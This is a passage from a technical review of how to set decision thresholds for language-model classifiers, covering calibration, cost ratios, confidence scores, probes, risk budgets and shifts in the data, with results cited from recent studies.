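*Bellman Language Models* (2026) proves that a wrong probability does no harm unless a decision threshold lies between it and the true one. In its example, a failed software test may point to a real fault or to an unreliable test. Ignoring a real fault wastes two hours, undoing a good change wastes one, and asking a person takes a quarter of an hour. Asking wastes the least time on average when the probability of a real fault is between 0.125 and 0.75, so an estimate of 0.3 leads to the same decision as the true probability of 0.5.

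Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, similarly point out that a classifier needs to be calibrated only at the threshold its costs imply. If the costs or base rate are uncertain, it needs to be calibrated over the range of thresholds that might apply. A low average calibration error therefore gives little assurance to an operator with a 10:1 cost ratio, because few of the cases in that average may lie near the 0.091 threshold.

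### Recalibrating the scores or fitting the cut-off

Recalibration and a directly fitted cut-off can produce the same decisions. Temperature scaling keeps the cases in the same order, so flagging at 0.091 after the correction selects the same cases as flagging at 0.001 before it. The methods differ in their assumptions and in what happens when circumstances change.

Fitting a cut-off directly requires only that positives tend to score higher than negatives and that scores keep the same meaning on new cases. The scores don't have to be probabilities. But the fitted cut-off can be unstable, because it depends on the few labelled cases near it.

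Recalibration uses all the labelled cases to fit one or two numbers, and the resulting probabilities work with any cost ratio. It fails if the assumed correction has the wrong shape near the threshold. Temperature scaling, for example, always leaves 0.5 at 0.5, so it can't fix a model that leans towards yes. Platt scaling can, because it multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another.

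A few hundred labels can be enough to fit a temperature. Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On common-sense questions, temperature scaling cut the model's calibration error from 14.4% to 3.5% and left accuracy unchanged at 85.3%. Combining its scores with those of a smaller model, with one fitted weight for each, cut the error to 2.8%. Refitting the weights on a fifth of the labelled data barely changed the results, except on one question set where a fifth was only about 60 examples. They didn't test decisions at a low threshold.

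#### Cost-aware calibration

Ordinary calibration penalizes overestimated and underestimated probabilities equally. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* (Yang and Bi, 2025) gives the two errors different costs. If underestimating a cancer risk is five times as bad as overestimating it, a reported risk of 70% costs 0.1 when the true risk is 60% and 0.5 when it is 80%.

The MetaCal method trains 100 classifiers on random resamples of the training data to get 100 probabilities for each case. At a 5:1 cost ratio, it takes the 84th lowest, a deliberately high estimate, and trains a final model to predict it. With decision trees, MetaCal had lower costs than the uncalibrated probabilities on all five tabular datasets, for example 0.058 against 0.082 for breast cancer. The gain was small (0.047 against 0.050) on film reviews that BERT, an older language model, had converted to numbers. Platt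 scaling did better on the reviews, with 0.033 when it used the unequal costs and 0.034 when it didn't.

Yang and Bi also warn that calibration which ignores unequal costs can be worse than no calibration. On credit card defaults, isotonic regression, a standard method that fits a rising curve to the scores, raised the cost-weighted calibration error from 0.010 to 0.450. But the unequal costs can't explain this increase, because the method also made the probabilities worse by the ordinary, unweighted measure. A weight of five can multiply the ordinary calibration error by at most five, so that error must have risen from at most 0.01 to at least 0.09.

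MetaCal's estimates might suit a patient who reads a risk score and decides whether to have a test. Code that applies p∗ shouldn't use them, because it would count the costs twice, once in the estimate and again in the threshold. At a 5:1 cost ratio, the threshold is 0.167. If MetaCal gave an estimate of 0.20 when the true risk was 0.12, the code would classify the case as positive at an expected cost of 0.88, whereas classifying it as negative would have an expected cost of 0.60.

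### Which score to use

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared label probabilities with written confidence scores for the reasoning model QwQ-32B on nine safety datasets. They set each cut-off so that at most 1% of safe items were wrongly flagged as unsafe.

| Score | Harmful items caught, no reasoning | Harmful items caught, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
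| Written confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, the written scores ranked the items much as the label probabilities did, but they caught nothing on five of the nine datasets, probably because the model kept writing the same few numbers. If more than 1% of the safe items share the top score, the only cut-off that stays within the cap flags nothing.

Reasoning improved accuracy but made the label probabilities less useful under the 1% cap on false alarms. In one example, the probability that a safe message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote, so the error looked as certain as a correct verdict. Ovalle and colleagues found the same problem in DeepSeek's scores. In the triage experiment, reasoning helped models apply stated costs, but a model doesn't have to apply them when the threshold is set in code, so an operator who does that may want to turn reasoning off. The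 1% cap suits tasks where false alarms are worse than misses, though. When misses are worse, the threshold should allow many more false alarms, and Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning caught up as they allowed more.

#### Coarse and hidden scores

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values across a set of film review sentences. More than half of its verdicts had a confidence of exactly 95%. An operator who rejected the least confident 23.6% of verdicts would get 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, the operator would have to move to the next available cut-off, which rejects 39.7%.

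Their remedy weights each possible digit by the probability the model gives it. If the model gives the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the units digit is certain to be 5, the score is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5 = 92. This method produced at least 630 different scores on each of four datasets, and 98% accuracy on the film reviews then required rejecting only 28.1% of the verdicts. But it needs token probabilities, and Merdjanovska and colleagues note that several major providers don't return them.

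Without them, the operator can query the model several times. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested 25 combinations of models and datasets. They converted each written confidence into a probability of "yes", so a "no" with 95% confidence became 0.05. The resulting scores ranked cases well but offered only 1 to 13 cut-offs for deciding which verdicts to trust. Recalibration can't add more cut-offs, because cases that share a score before recalibration still share one afterwards.

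Asking ten narrower questions per case and combining the answers usually gave more than 100 cut-offs, but sometimes made the ranking of cases less accurate. For GPT-4.1-mini on biomedical questions, the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of discrimination, fell from 0.953 to 0.667. Asking the original question in ten paraphrases avoided this drop (0.960) and improved the result for a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a language inference task from 0.799 to 0.952. With both methods, the operator pays for ten calls per case.

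Some companies now sell models that return probabilities. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested one of these, TypeSafe's Jev, on statements with known probabilities. Jev's estimates were off by 0.08 on average when the query contained only the statement, and by 0.24 when Jev had to choose between "True" and "False". In one of Porcedda's examples, correcting this distortion turns 0.632 into 0.400, which reverses the decision even when both errors cost the same. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which had to be true, added up to 1.14 when each label had its own question. A cut-off fitted with one form of question may therefore be wrong for another.

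### Capping misses with a probe

A model's activations can also supply the score. In *LLM Representations for Enhanced Asymmetric Error Classification*, Chaudhary, Vega and colleagues trained linear probes to find unsafe chatbot replies, sentences that help answer a medical question, and database columns that a query needs. In all three tasks, a miss is worse than a false alarm. Following Neyman and Pearson's approach, they capped the miss rate at 10% and tried to keep false alarms low.

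To set the cut-off, they held back half of the positives from training and ranked them by probe score. A cut-off that missed exactly 10% of these would miss more than 10% of new positives about half the time, so they chose a more lenient one, for which the true miss rate should have at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 10% cap. The table compares three of the 12 probes with the prompted models they came from.

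| Task and model | Prompted model: misses | Prompted model: false alarms | Probe: misses | Probe: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, Llama Guard 3 8B | 46% | 4% | 9% | 29% |
| Medical sentences, Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 20% | 11% | 48% |
| Database columns, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62% | 4% | 9% | 11% |

Half of the replies were unsafe, so the first probe is better even if a miss is slightly less bad than a false alarm. Only 8% of the medical sentences were relevant. Per 1,000 sentences, the second probe avoids about 23 misses but adds about 258 false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

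Six of the 12 probes missed more than 10% of the test positives, and one missed 14%. With a 5% failure rate, far fewer probes should have exceeded 10%. Chaudhary and colleagues fitted a probe to every layer and then picked the best layer for each model, which tends to favour lucky cut-offs. They also drew many sentences from the same question, so the cases weren't independent.

Much of the improvement probably came from the cut-off rather than the activations. Ordinary probes with the default cut-off missed 85% to 100% of the positives in the two tasks where positives were rare. Chaudhary and colleagues didn't try the same procedure on the models' label probabilities. Doing so would have been a fairer comparison and easier to deploy.

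### Capping the share of misses among cleared items

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, cap a different quantity, the share of cleared items that are actually positive. With a 5% budget, at most one in 20 of the messages a moderator lets through may be harmful. The system clears as many items as it can within the budget and blocks the rest.

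They compared three ways of choosing the cut-off. The naive rule sets it equal to the budget, which is safe if the scores are calibrated. The empirical rule clears as many cases as possible while staying within the budget on labelled data. The third, Learn Then Test, raises the cut-off in steps. At each step, it checks that the chance of seeing so few misses would be at most 10% if the true share of misses were above the budget, and it stops at the first failure. For a 5% budget, it needs at least 45 cleared cases even if none is a miss, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.10.

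The table covers six budgets and 47 combinations of models and datasets on moderation, safety and document filtering.

| Rule | Gave a usable result (of 282) | Went over budget on test data | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42% | 7.1 points |
| Empirical | 209 | 52% | 1.2 points |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 8% | 0.1 points |

The naive rule can err badly in either direction. On one moderation dataset with a 15% budget, 60.9% of the prompts that the model Span-01 cleared were harmful. On another with the same budget, only 3.3% of the prompts that Jev cleared were harmful, but it cleared just 68.7% of the harmless ones. Learn Then Test raised that to 96.8%, with 12.8% of the cleared prompts harmful. The empirical rule's frequent overruns are less worrying because it sets the threshold at the edge of the budget, so chance alone should push it over about half the time, usually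 by a small amount.

A budget like this doesn't minimise the cost of errors, because it limits an average. Suppose a system clears 90 messages with a 1% chance of being harmful and ten with a 60% chance. The average is 6.9%, which is within a 10% budget, but at a cost ratio of 10:1 the system should have blocked the ten. The budget also has no effect when positives are rare. Only 2.7% of the Bluesky posts in Majumdar and colleagues' sample were harmful, so a moderator that never flagged anything would meet a 5% budget. By contrast, 44% to 67% of the items in Messoudi and Mansar's datasets were positive.

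### When the labelled cases are few or out of date

In the table of 1,000 posts, the cut-off of 0.05 beats 0.20 by 25 points at a 10:1 ratio. Three more misses at 0.05 would reverse that, so even with 50 harmful posts, the best cut-off is uncertain. Methods that offer guarantees don't select a cut-off when there is too little data. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), 25 labelled examples were too few to certify any cut-off for a 10% error rate, even one that made no errors.

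A known change in the base rate is easier to handle. If the share of harmful posts falls from 5% to 1%, but harmful and harmless posts otherwise look the same as before, each harmful post in the labelled set should count 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 times, and each harmless one 0.99/0.95 = 1.04 times. At a cost ratio of 10:1, the reweighted costs are about 66 for a cut-off of 0.50, 85 for 0.20 and 109 for 0.05, so 0.50 is now the best of the three. With recalibrated probabilities, the operator can also convert each one to the new base rate, as Flores and colleagues do. A probability of 0.30 becomes 0.076, so the post now passes at a threshold of 0.091.

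Thresholds are harder to set for new kinds of content, because the same score can mean something different there. For one detector of malicious prompts in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Moon's external rule also did worse than never answering when it was moved from one question set to another.

A cut-off moved to a new dataset can also be too cautious. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, one model answered 69.5% of science questions with a cut-off fitted on similar questions, but 28.8% with one fitted on a general exam. Two other models answered none with the exam cut-off. Cut-offs transferred better in *CARE* (2026), which checks medical summaries for omissions. Of 20 moved between datasets, 19 kept the error rate within a 15% limit and the other reached 15.5%. Their error rates had started well below the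 limit, which left room for the change but sent more material to reviewers than necessary.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) deals with such changes by certifying a separate cut-off for each known kind of data. It monitors incoming cases for drift and falls back on a conservative cut-off for anything unfamiliar. This limits the damage from new data, but the operator still needs labels for each kind of data.

A new model version or a reworded prompt requires the same check as new data, even if the cases stay the same. If refitting the cut-off recovers most of the loss, as it did in Shi and colleagues' robot task, the ranking is intact and refitting with new labels will fix the problem. Otherwise, the new model or prompt separates the classes less well.

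Changing the cut-off cannot correct a model's poor ranking of inputs. On a set of prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in a model's input, Messoudi and Mansar found that Span-01 had an area under the ROC curve of 0.29, meaning it tended to score harmless inputs higher than attacks. Another small model, Kev-0.8B, did slightly worse than chance at spotting unsafe behaviour by AI agents (0.46). Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples from several tasks raised this to 0.94.

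### Costs that differ from case to case

Using a single fitted cut-off assumes that every miss costs the same. In Elkan's credit card example, the right threshold depends on the size of the purchase. Code can calculate a threshold for each purchase, but this is useful only if the probabilities are calibrated. The need for varying thresholds is the best reason to recalibrate instead of fitting a cut-off directly.

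Costs that vary between examples also change how good a classifier looks. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* weights each error by a cost for that example, based on, for instance, how strongly human annotators agreed on the label. Some models with a 5% error rate had a cost-weighted rate of only 1.8%, because most of their mistakes were on ambiguous examples. Training with the same costs did not help consistently.

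Agreement among annotators is a questionable measure of harm, though. Annotators may split evenly over whether a message is a real threat, yet missing it could be far worse than missing an obvious insult. An operator who weighted errors by agreement would then give little weight to the errors that could do the most harm.

### Costs in the prompt or in code

The main advantage of a cost instruction is that it needs no labelled cases, so an operator can write one on the first day of a new policy, when no examples exist. It can also describe costs that are hard to put in a table, such as "missing a threat is much worse if the target is a child". A cut-off can't account for that unless something else identifies the target.

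It is less certain whether the model follows the instruction. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), models chose between acting on their own prediction and passing the case on. Given the costs, they should have acted only when they were more than 75% confident. The table shows how often they made the better choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Costs stated, little or no reasoning | 63.9% | 75.8% |
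| Reasoning, no costs stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated, with reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Without either, Qwen scored 62.0%, so stating the costs alone hardly helped it. Smolin and Wilder found that their strongest model came closest to the thresholds stated in its prompts, and that weaker models did progressively worse. The case for setting the threshold in code is therefore strongest for small, cheap models. When Moon supplied the probability and raised the stated threshold by 0.40, the thresholds that two families of small models used rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, whereas a threshold set in code would have risen by the full 0.40.

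Setting the threshold in code also leaves the model's estimates unchanged. In the diagnosis experiments, stating costs changed the probabilities that several models reported, and an instruction about certainty can also change label scores. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B, with reasoning on, to flag only text it was at least 90% certain was unsafe, the share of toxic messages it caught under the 1% cap rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. This useful gain came from a change in the scores, so an operator who adds such an instruction has to refit the cut-off.

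An operator with no labels can still use code to compare the model's raw probabilities with p∗. This removes errors in applying the costs but does not correct the model's overconfidence. In the triage experiment, a single fitted threshold already reproduced most of each model's decisions, so making the final decision in code would lose little there. It would also gain little for models that already follow the stated costs closely.

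An operator can also split the task between prompts and code. In one query, which doesn't mention costs, the model estimates the probability. In a second, it identifies the kind of harm the post would do if it were real. Code then looks up the cost of missing that kind of harm and calculates the threshold. The operator still sets the costs, while the model accounts for details found only in the text. But if the model mistakes a threat against a child for an ordinary insult, the code will apply the wrong threshold.
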